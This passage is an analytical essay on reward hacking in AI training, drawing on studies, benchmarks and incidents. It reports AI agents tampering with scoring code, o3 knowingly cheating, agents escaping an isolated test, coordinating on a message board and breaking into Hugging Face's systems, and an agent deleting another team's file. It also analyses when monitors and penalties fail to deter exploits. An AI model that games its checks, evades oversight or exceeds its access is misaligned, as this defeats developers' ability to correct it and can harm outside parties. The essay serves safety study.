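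In one experiment, the fine-tuning set always contained 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. All three small models tested were slowest to start exploiting at 5%. Two of them also ended with lower exploit rates at 5%, while the third reached about 80% at every proportion. The examples also affected how the models cheated. A model fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions cheated almost exclusively by tampering with the check, as o4-mini had done, while one that had found an exploit unaided changed the puzzle.

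Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data, which kept cheating near zero throughout later training and left the model with a higher true reward than any other remedy they tried. The search for an exploit therefore largely needs to happen only once for each line of models and data. They could remove the exploits because the puzzle has an exact check of the true objective. Developers without such a check may pass an exploit on without noticing.

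### Cheaper samples

If each answer has probability ε of being an exploit, the first exploit appears after 1/ε answers on average, so the expected cost of finding it is the price of an answer divided by ε. At one cent per answer, a one-in-a-million exploit costs about $10,000 to find. Both costs depend on the price of computing, which is falling quickly.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall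 estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

Applying the 13-fold rate to exploit search is an extrapolation. That rate measures the fall in the lowest price at which any available model can reach a fixed score, and much of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work for less. A training run has to sample from the model it is training, and checking the answers and updating the weights add to the cost. Hardware alone improves much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grows about 49% a year. After two years, the $10,000 search would cost about $4,500 at the hardware rate and about $60 at the 13-fold rate. The actual cost could lie anywhere between these, since better training software also lowers the price of a sample.

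Small searches are already very cheap. Prime Intellect reports that one of its runs took 30 minutes and cost $0.64.

Someone hunting for a bug in a financial contract pays for every attempt and can stop when the search costs more than the prize. A training run already generates samples to teach the task, so finding an exploit among them costs nothing extra, and nobody compares that cost with the gain. Which exploits turn up depends on the size of the run, since N answers are likely to include any exploit more common than about one in N. If a lower cost per answer lets a developer generate 13 times as many answers on the same budget, the run will reach exploits about 13 times as rare. If the developer spends the savings on a larger model instead, the number of samples may not grow, but the new model may produce the exploit more or less often than the old one.

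## Whether more capable models exploit more

A more capable model usually needs fewer attempts to find an exploit. It also needs fewer attempts to do the task properly, so greater capability can make exploits either more or less common. The outcome depends on which number falls faster, and that varies from task to task.

### The relative price of an exploit

Let s be the share of a model's answers that pass a check honestly, and e the share that pass it through an exploit. An honest pass then takes 1/s answers on average, and an exploit takes 1/e. If both earn the same reward, the exploits' share of passing answers is

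e / (s + e)

Training reinforces the answers that pass, so as this share grows, more of the reinforcement goes to the exploit. Greater capability reduces the share only if it raises s by a larger factor than it raises e.

Suppose that on every task a weaker model passes by using an exploit in 0.1% of its answers, and a stronger model does so in 1%. The table combines these rates with hypothetical honest pass rates.

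| Task | Honest passes, weaker model | Honest passes, stronger model | Exploits among passes, weaker model | Exploits among passes, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Hard | 1% | 40% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| Very hard | 0.01% | 0.05% | 91% | 95% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On the hard task, the more capable model needs an average of 100 answers to produce an exploit, down from 1,000, but only 2.5 to produce an honest pass, down from 100, so exploits make up a smaller share of its passing answers. On the easy task, the weaker model already passes honestly half the time, so the honest pass rate s can at most double, while the exploit rate e rises tenfold. On the impossible task, s is zero for every model, so greater capability only makes the exploit easier to find, and the chance that 100 answers include at least one exploit rises from about 10%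 to 63%.

As models become more capable, the share of all answers that are exploits can rise while the share of passes that are exploits falls. On the hard task, the stronger model's answers are ten times as likely to be exploits as the weaker model's, but its passes are less likely to be exploits. Two studies of the same models could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they reported different shares.

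A model that can plan may also compare exploiting the flaw with solving the task honestly before trying either. If it does, its behaviour can switch abruptly when one starts to take less effort than the other, including time. A model with limited time may choose a ten-minute exploit over a ten-hour honest solution, even if the honest solution is certain to work.

### When an exploit scores higher than honest work

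With a graded score, an exploit may earn more than the best honest behaviour. In that case, making honest behaviour easier doesn't help, because a better optimizer will still select the exploit once it can reach it.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They used four simulated environments: highway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained agents on them from scratch. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. In some environments they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

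Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, true reward fell suddenly. One of the four was the traffic exploit described earlier, in which self-driving cars block the on-ramp. Smaller networks merged the cars, slightly slowing the traffic behind them, and only networks above a certain size learned to stop them on the ramp. Stopping them raised the average speed, which the proxy rewarded, but lengthened the average commute. Merging could not match that speed because it always slows other cars.

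Results for the other measures of capability were mostly similar. When the traffic agent had finer control over acceleration, its proxy reward stayed about the same while its true reward fell. In the COVID simulation, giving the agent better information about infections through more testing slightly lowered the true reward.

The kind of flaw also mattered. Larger networks lowered the true reward in one of the four cases where the proxy measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and in four of the five where it measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing in only part of the environment. With one of the apparently safe proxies, in Riverraid, the true reward still fell after long enough training.

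In another Riverraid task, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game score. Larger networks earned more reward by playing as intended, because they flew better and survived longer, and their game scores rose as they passed more checkpoints. But the flaw remained, and some agents exploited it through a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

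These were small networks with no knowledge of what their designers wanted, and the experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Later that year, Gao and colleagues tested two sizes of language model and found no clear effect of size on overoptimization. Pan and colleagues did show that a flaw can look harmless across a wide range of capability and then cause a sharp drop in true reward, with little warning from the earlier trend.

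### Frontier models that knew they were cheating

By 2025, models could describe what a user wanted and still exploit the scoring. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, documents this for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

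Across HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, at about 30% of runs, and on one task o3 cheated in every run. METR's possible explanations are that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, that the tasks may have been harder, and that the surrounding software was different. A visible scoring function makes cheating easier and a harder task makes honest success more difficult, so both would increase the effort of honest work relative to cheating. The comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

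Many of o3's attempts to cheat failed, and METR found them only by reading every run of the affected tasks. One way capability could matter is that a stronger model with the same tendency to cheat would succeed more often. METR also had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, but had not measured the rate across models.

The evaluation itself gave o3 no reward. METR interprets the cheating as a habit that was rewarded during training and that o3 carried over to similar tasks. If so, the behavior depends on whether exploits were worth the effort during training. Making an exploit not worth the effort in later use won't necessarily stop a model that has already learned to look for one.

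### Impossible tasks and the Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case began with tasks that had no honest solution. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. The models ran as agents, able to use a computer and work for long periods, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

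According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on an improvised message board where agents shared ways to cheat. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be possible, but the pattern matches what the relative-price argument predicts when s is close to zero.

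METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also concludes that the cheating usually began with agents that had received an impossible task by mistake. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

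The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks online, while METR found that most of them were trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours, the agents found a way to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. In METR's account, the exploit already took little effort, but the agents' mistaken assumption made it seem to require much more. The extra effort didn't lead them back to honest work, because honest work couldn't succeed on an impossible task.

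Working together also reduced the effort needed to exploit flaws. An agent that found something useful could post it for hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The usual calculation, in which each model needs 1/e attempts of its own, no longer holds when every agent can use one agent's discovery.

The attack clearly required capability, since weaker models given the same tasks could not have found and combined so many security flaws. Persistence also mattered. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more room to reason. It also found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the main model involved. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program using only queries to it, but it found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded the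 result. OpenAI says the scale of training makes it hard to guarantee that every task has an intended solution.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar case at the institute. A misconfigured test was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to reach the institute's systems. In both cases, the designers had accidentally set s to zero and given the model plenty of time, with no reward for reporting that the task could not be done.

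### Evidence that stronger models exploit less

On ordinary programming tasks, stronger models often do better. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a small program for reading data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering separately, while a hidden test would use both in one query. The written instructions already required everything in the hidden tests, so an honest solution should pass both sets.

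Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge used as a rough measure of capability. The gap remained even for the strongest models, and giving agents more steps to improve their code did not reliably reduce it.

This gap is a broad measure of reward hacking. It includes deliberate cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests, but also honest attempts whose features work individually and fail when combined. A model may therefore have a smaller gap because it writes better software, even if it is just as willing to cheat. SpecBench mainly shows that s rises with capability, and gives little evidence about e.

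The gap also grew with project size. With each tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on projects over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small projects also had large gaps.

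Part of the explanation may be that the number of tests did not grow with the size of the projects. The short projects averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, and the long ones 45,600 lines and 54 tests, so the number of tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to just over one. Building a working system took much more effort on the long projects, but passing the visible tests without one probably took only slightly more.

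People give stronger models harder work. A new model may therefore have a smaller gap than its predecessor on every SpecBench project and still have a larger average gap in use, if developers give it projects ten times as big.

Another comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan, shows very large differences in how often 20 current models cheat across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as covering 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

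OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, cheated in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models available, so the ranking does not fit a simple rule that more capable models cheat more.

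### Training against exploitation

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because developers also train their models not to cheat. A model's cheating rate is roughly the product of two quantities:

cheating rate = (share of tasks where it can find an exploit) × (share of those where it uses one)

Suppose a weaker model can find an exploit in 10% of tasks and uses it 80% of the time, while a stronger one can find an exploit in 60% of tasks but uses it only 5% of the time. The weaker model cheats in 8% of tasks and the stronger one in 3%, so the stronger model is safer as long as its restraint holds. If something removed that restraint, its rate could rise to 60%, compared with at most 10% for the weaker model. A low score on Gray Swan's test doesn't show whether a model rarely finds exploits or rarely uses the ones it finds.

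In July, for example, OpenAI's models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and in November the company released the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's ranking. Its models probably hadn't become worse at finding exploits between those dates. Differences in training, instructions and test scenarios are more plausible explanations, but the published rates aren't enough to distinguish between them.

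Instructions alone can greatly change how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs when given no warning against cheating, and in 8.5% when given a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test software.

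OpenAI found an even larger effect in preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident. The instructions and software from its coding product reduced attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of their previous rate. By contrast, METR's 2025 instructions to o3 not to cheat on one task had almost no effect. The effect of instructions evidently depends on the model and the setting, and they can change a model's behavior without changing its ability to exploit a flaw.

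AISI compared models on its own cybersecurity tests and found no clear trend between capability and how often models tried to cheat. Every model cheated at least some of the time. AISI's explanation is that training methods, including training for alignment with human intentions, affect the rate at least as much as ability does.

A cleaner approach is to train models of several sizes in the same way on the same flawed rewards. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, did this with text versions of simple grid-based games, which have a visible reward and a hidden measure of the true objective. For models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised the visible reward and generally widened the gap between it and the hidden measure. Larger models did not avoid the problem, though the researchers trained the largest one for less time in some games.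 They think the models' initial competence was partly to blame, because a model that can already collect some reward settles on that strategy before it has explored enough to find a better one.

Their tests of existing models gave more mixed results. In a boat-racing game, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one rewarded square, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger reasoning model, completed laps as intended. The laps earned more visible reward, averaging 24.1 points compared with 9.4, so a better player would have had no reason to use GPT-5-mini's exploit. But in a tomato-watering game, the same Qwen model earned twice as much visible reward as true reward, while a version without extended reasoning had no gap between the two.

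### Why the barrier might eventually fail

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a fixed objective based on outcomes becomes dangerous once an agent is capable enough. Its example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. The designer rewards the agent for fewer outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The paper compares this to the altered unit tests reported in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of how readily language models exploit test cases.

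In Marklund and colleagues' model, every possible outcome has a true reward, and an agent that knows its environment perfectly maximizes a proxy. They compare two results. The first is the best result from a policy that knows nothing about the environment or the true reward, such as an untrained network. A robot controlled this way falls over and does little harm. The second is the result of perfectly optimizing a reward unrelated to what people want. The same robot would then be extremely competent and would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They assume the second result is much worse, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T somewhere between the two.

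To stay above that threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/a) · [ T · log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) · log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B)) ]

Here B is the average result of optimizing the best unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The quantity a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The part in brackets reflects the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome. The designer has to identify about 1/a safe outcomes in advance, because most of them will turn out to be unreachable in the environment the agent actually faces.

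If T is 0.5 and B is 0.01, the bracket equals 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward. The largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues tested has 300,000 comparisons, which supply at most 300,000 bits because each records a choice between two answers. If a is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect a real coding agent to require far more, because they suppose that specifying even one outcome could take terabytes. How much information a designer would need depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

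The theorem makes the very strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. But a person who objects to an agent breaking into one company's computers almost certainly objects to it breaking into another's, and a single rule can cover both. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward. Learning the reward of one outcome then reveals the reward of the rest of its group, but nothing about other groups. If all the outcomes in a group are reachable in the same environments, the required information doesn't fall. Reward models also usually start from language models trained on human writing, which contains much information about what people want beyond the preference labels.

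Another theorem supports limiting capability. For any positive information budget, some proxy does better than the uninformed policy if a KL penalty restrains the agent enough. The theorem requires only that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. This matches the early part of the overoptimization curves, where a flawed reward model still improves the answers. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is or how much restraint is needed.

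A different argument uses metastability from physics. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it, even though ice is more stable. Desired behaviour may be similar, in that small changes to the policy lower the reward but a larger change reaches an exploit that earns more. Good starting behaviour and a KL penalty keep the policy where it is, and each repaired flaw removes one exploit. More optimization makes training more likely to find another, and agents with more tools and time have more possible exploits.

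A training run is much more likely to find an exploit when there are many of them, even if each is hard to find. Suppose that a run has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any particular exploit, independently of the others. With a thousand possible exploits, the chance of finding at least one is 0.1%. With a million, it is 63%, and repairing half of them only lowers it to 39%. A designer who repairs flaws one at a time can therefore fix many of them with little benefit. A repair that blocks many exploits at once, such as removing the agent's access to the scoring software, helps more.

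Metastability describes the traffic experiment well, because stopping the car earned more than merging and larger networks switched to stopping suddenly. It fits a pass/fail check on a solvable task less well, because an honest solution already earns the maximum reward and an exploit can only match it. An impossible task is a third case, because no honest behaviour earns a reward that would let the policy settle into it.

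Falling cheating rates don't refute either argument, because both concern some higher, unspecified level of capability, which also makes them hard to test. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies caused no fall in true reward as networks grew, which could mean that no better exploit existed or that the networks were still too small to find it. Following one model on one set of tasks as training continues gives more informative evidence. OpenAI did this and found that cheating rose during training, but it published few details about the tasks.

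The Hugging Face incident supports the claim that competence can be more dangerous than incompetence, but a shortage of information about human preferences did not cause it. OpenAI later ran preliminary tests of an automatic reviewer, a second model that it already used in its coding product, on some of the recorded runs. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The information needed to recognise the attack as wrong was therefore available, but nothing in the evaluation used it to stop the agents.

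## Oversight as an expected penalty

Developers use people, automated checks and other models to look for exploits, and they can penalize the ones they find. This oversight adds a penalty that depends on detection, whereas a KL penalty and the effort of search apply whether or not anyone notices the exploit.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this assumption, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

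The same calculation works for exploits. Suppose an exploit gains G points if it goes undetected and loses F points if someone detects it, which happens with probability p. Its average payoff is

(1 − p) · G − p · F

which is positive only if

p < G / (G + F)

Suppose an undetected exploit gains 1 point (G = 1) and a detected one loses 9 (F = 9). The exploit then gains points on average only if the detection rate is below 10%. At a detection rate of 20%, it loses 1.0 point on average, and at 5% it gains 0.5. Oversight can therefore deter an exploit while missing most instances of it, but a fall in the detection rate can make the exploit worthwhile even if the penalty stays the same.

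This assumes that the alternative to exploiting earns nothing. If honest work earns H points on average, the exploit is the better choice only if

p < (G − H) / (G + F)

If honest work earns half a point, the threshold in the example falls from 10% to 5%, and if it earns the full point, any chance of detection is enough.

For someone who cares only about the average payoff, a larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. Raising F to 99 lowers the threshold to 1%. Police and courts are expensive, so Becker found that the cheapest way to deter such offenders would be to catch very few and punish them very severely. This works less well on people who like taking risks, because they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

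### What a penalty means in training

For a model in training, a penalty is a change to its weight update. The mildest penalty is to discard the sample, which makes F zero. Undetected exploits are still rewarded, so training reinforces the exploit at any detection rate below 100%. A filter that discards 95% of exploits slows the learning of the exploit roughly as much as making it 20 times rarer would, but doesn't reverse it. Giving a detected exploit a score of zero works better if other answers to the same problem pass, because zero is then below the group's average.

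A negative reward makes F greater than zero, but GRPO limits its effect because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one exploit and seven failures that score zero. The exploit's advantage is about +2.5 if it goes undetected and about −2.5 if a monitor catches it, whether F is 9 or 9,000. When exploits are this rare, training therefore reinforces them on average unless the monitor catches more than half of them. Algorithms that skip the division don't have this limit.

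Large penalties can also weaken the training signal from honest work. Suppose the group contains one honest pass worth 1 point, six failures and one exploit. If the exploit scores zero, the honest pass's advantage is 2.8 higher than a failure's. The difference shrinks to 0.3 if the exploit scores −9, and to 0.03 if it scores −99. The model then learns to avoid the exploit but almost nothing about solving the problem.

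False alarms limit how large the penalty can be under any algorithm. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, a penalty of 9 reduces the average reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.9, and a penalty of 99 reduces it to zero. Severe penalties therefore require a very accurate monitor. Penalizing the exploits a monitor detects can also select for exploits it misses.

### A field experiment on audits

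Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of detection in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a publicly funded road. Officials in 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely check their project and read out the findings at a public meeting. The other villages had the usual audit chance of about 4%.

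To measure theft, engineers dug ten core samples in each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The researchers also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost of the road with what the village had reported spending. They built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears without theft.

On average, 27.7% of reported spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. The difference of 8.5 percentage points fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts, the difference was 9.1 points and statistically significant. The engineers finished their measurements before the final audits, so the villages were mainly responding to the threat of an audit. Each audit cost about $335 and reduced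 theft by about $468.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing even when an audit was certain, because audits did not always lead to punishment. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and rarely proved theft. The p in the deterrence condition is the chance that an offender is penalized, and that chance was far below 100%. The size of the penalty seems to have mattered too. In audited villages where the head faced an election within two years, the estimated share of missing money was only about 6%.

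Some officials may have switched to benefits that the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The average for all households was 30%. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that favouritism replaced some of the theft, but officials may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

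### Work that the score leaves out

Economists have a general model of what happens when incentives cover only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

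In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can pay a bonus only for those it can measure. The worker will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works, and the job is worthless if done without care. If both tasks are equally tiring, any bonus for speed makes the contractor put all effort into speed. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the effort as the homeowner asks. The fixed fee is therefore better than any bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

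When the tasks compete less directly, some bonus may be worthwhile. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for a unit of measured work is its value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If a measured unit is worth $1 and displaces 0.6 units of unmeasured work worth $1 each, the best bonus is $0.40. If the unmeasured work is worth $2 a unit instead, the best bonus is −$0.20, so the employer should discourage the measured work.

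In AI training, this is a reason to optimize less strongly when the score omits something important. The starting model is like the worker on a fixed wage, because it already does some useful work without further reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should restrict outside activities most when they cannot measure performance well. Similarly, a developer can remove a model's access to tools it doesn't need for the task.

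Even careful tests can miss something important. In one experiment, Claude developed methods for correcting alignment failures, and Anthropic rejected those that damaged a predetermined set of capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that the methods it accepted may have damaged capabilities it did not measure.

### Whether coverage can keep up

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They divide the quality of an agent's work into N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers K. If a dimension has true value w and reward weight r, the agent gives it a weight of

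λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not

Here λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's actual goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Whenever λ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into what the evaluation leaves out.

More tools make full coverage harder. With T tools, an evaluator has to check whether the agent uses each tool correctly and whether it combines them correctly. Wang and Huang assume that a constant share α of all pairs of tools interact in a way that needs its own check, so

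N ≥ T + α · T(T − 1)/2

If each check costs at least c, a budget of C pays for at most C/c checks. The share of dimensions covered is then at most

2C / ( α · c · T(T − 1) )

which approaches zero if the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the share of interacting pairs stays constant. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by saying that combining tools would be pointless if the share were zero. But in a middle case, each new tool interacts with a limited number of others. The table compares this case with a constant share for a developer who can run five checks per tool.

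| Tools | Dimensions if 10% of pairs interact | Coverage | Dimensions if each tool interacts with 10 others | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 595 | 84% | 600 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 10% | 6,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 5,009,500 | 1% | 60,000 | 83% |

With 100 tools, the two assumptions are almost indistinguishable, so a small system provides little evidence about which one will hold for a large system. Software engineers often try to limit the connections between components, which supports the smaller count. But an agent looking for an exploit can combine tools in ways their designers never intended. Some exploits may need three or more tools, and the number of possible triples grows with the cube of the number of tools.

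Checking may also take less effort than in the model, because one rule can cover many combinations of tools. For example, blocking all outside connections stops every combination that needs the internet. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by arguing that an evaluator that returns a single score covers only one dimension. But a single score can depend on many aspects of the work, just as a program can fail a test suite for many reasons. In their own model, the agent maximizes one number that combines separate weights for every dimension.

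Even in Wang and Huang's model, lower coverage doesn't always make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose all dimensions are equally valuable, quality rises with the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5. If the reward weight of each covered dimension equals its true value, misdirected effort wastes 5.7% of the possible value when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, but only 0.5% when it covers 1%, because the evaluation then redirects little of the agent's effort. If the total reward instead stays the same and is concentrated on the covered dimensions, the same drop in coverage raises the loss from 18% to 80%. Training often concentrates reward in this way, because passing a check earns the same point however little the check covers.

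The theorem therefore shows how coverage could fall behind, but not that it must or how much harm would follow. Wang and Huang suggest testing this by giving the same model more tools and measuring the quality of the aspects that the evaluation ignores, but they do not report running the test.

### When repairs fell behind

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes oversight falling behind. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments (the tasks and software in which models learn) faster than it could vet them. An automated system flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case. Reward hacks and faulty setups began "outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

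In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software and the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. It later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, which left flawed environments in training longer.

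A detection rate is the product of several rates, so it can fall even if the monitor works as well as before. Suppose a developer reviews half of a model's work, the monitor flags 80% of the exploits in it, and reviewers uphold half of those flags. The detection rate is 20%. If the model does four times as much work and the developer reviews the same amount as before, the rate falls to 5%. With the gain and penalty from the earlier example, the exploit's expected value rises from a loss of one point to a gain of half a point.

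Anthropic believes that its repairs prevented worse behaviour. To test what might have happened without them, it trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the production models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. The comparison supports removing exploitable environments, but it probably overstates the harm from ordinary neglect, because the model trained on a concentrated set of them.

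The backlog grew because Anthropic was adding environments quickly, so it is not evidence that the number of checks grows with the square of the number of tools. The freeze also shows that a developer can catch up by slowing down. But Anthropic wrote in a later report that monitoring models and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance.

### Making honest reports pay

Oversight can also raise the reward for honesty, which is H in the deterrence condition. This matters most for impossible tasks, where an exploit may otherwise be the only way to get any reward. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable before running it. Some faulty tasks will still get through, so a developer could also let the model report them and reward correct reports.

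A useful report would contain evidence that a judge can check, such as proof that a required file is missing. The model would also state the probability q that the judge will uphold the report. Training could then score this estimate with the Brier score, a penalty of (q − 1)² if the judge upholds the report and q² if not. If the true chance is u, the average penalty is

(q − u)² + u(1 − u)

which is lowest when q equals u. A model that expects a 30% chance and claims 90% has an average penalty of 0.57, compared with 0.21 if it gives its real estimate. Exaggerating therefore doesn't pay.

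This score does not by itself encourage reporting, because a model that stays silent avoids the penalty. The developer could ask for an estimate at random points in ordinary tasks, or plant impossible tasks and penalize the model for not reporting them. But the model might learn to recognize the planted tasks and report only those.

Rewarding upheld reports creates the opposite problem. Suppose an upheld report earns half a point, and the judge wrongly upholds 10% of false ones. A false report then earns 0.05 points on average. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, this is five times what it would earn by trying. Deducting 0.1 points for each rejected report makes false reports lose points on average, but it also discourages honest reports when the model thinks the chance of being upheld is below about 17%.

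The reports are also only as trustworthy as the judge. If a judge upholds one kind of baseless but persuasive report 70% of the time, the model gets its best Brier score by predicting 70%, even though the task is solvable. The judge's decision is then another proxy reward with its own flaws. A developer can send a random sample of decisions to a more expensive judge and the hardest cases to people, but the number of these reviews has to grow with the number of reports.

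## Why known mispricings persist in markets

Traders who exploit a pricing error usually help correct it, because buying the underpriced asset raises its price and selling the overpriced one lowers it. Yet some large errors have lasted for months or years after they became widely known.

### Palm and 3Com

On 2 March 2000, the network equipment company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld computers, to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders before the end of the year. They would receive 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share (Lamont and Thaler, 2003, *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*). A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share, since its owner would also keep a stake in the rest of 3Com.

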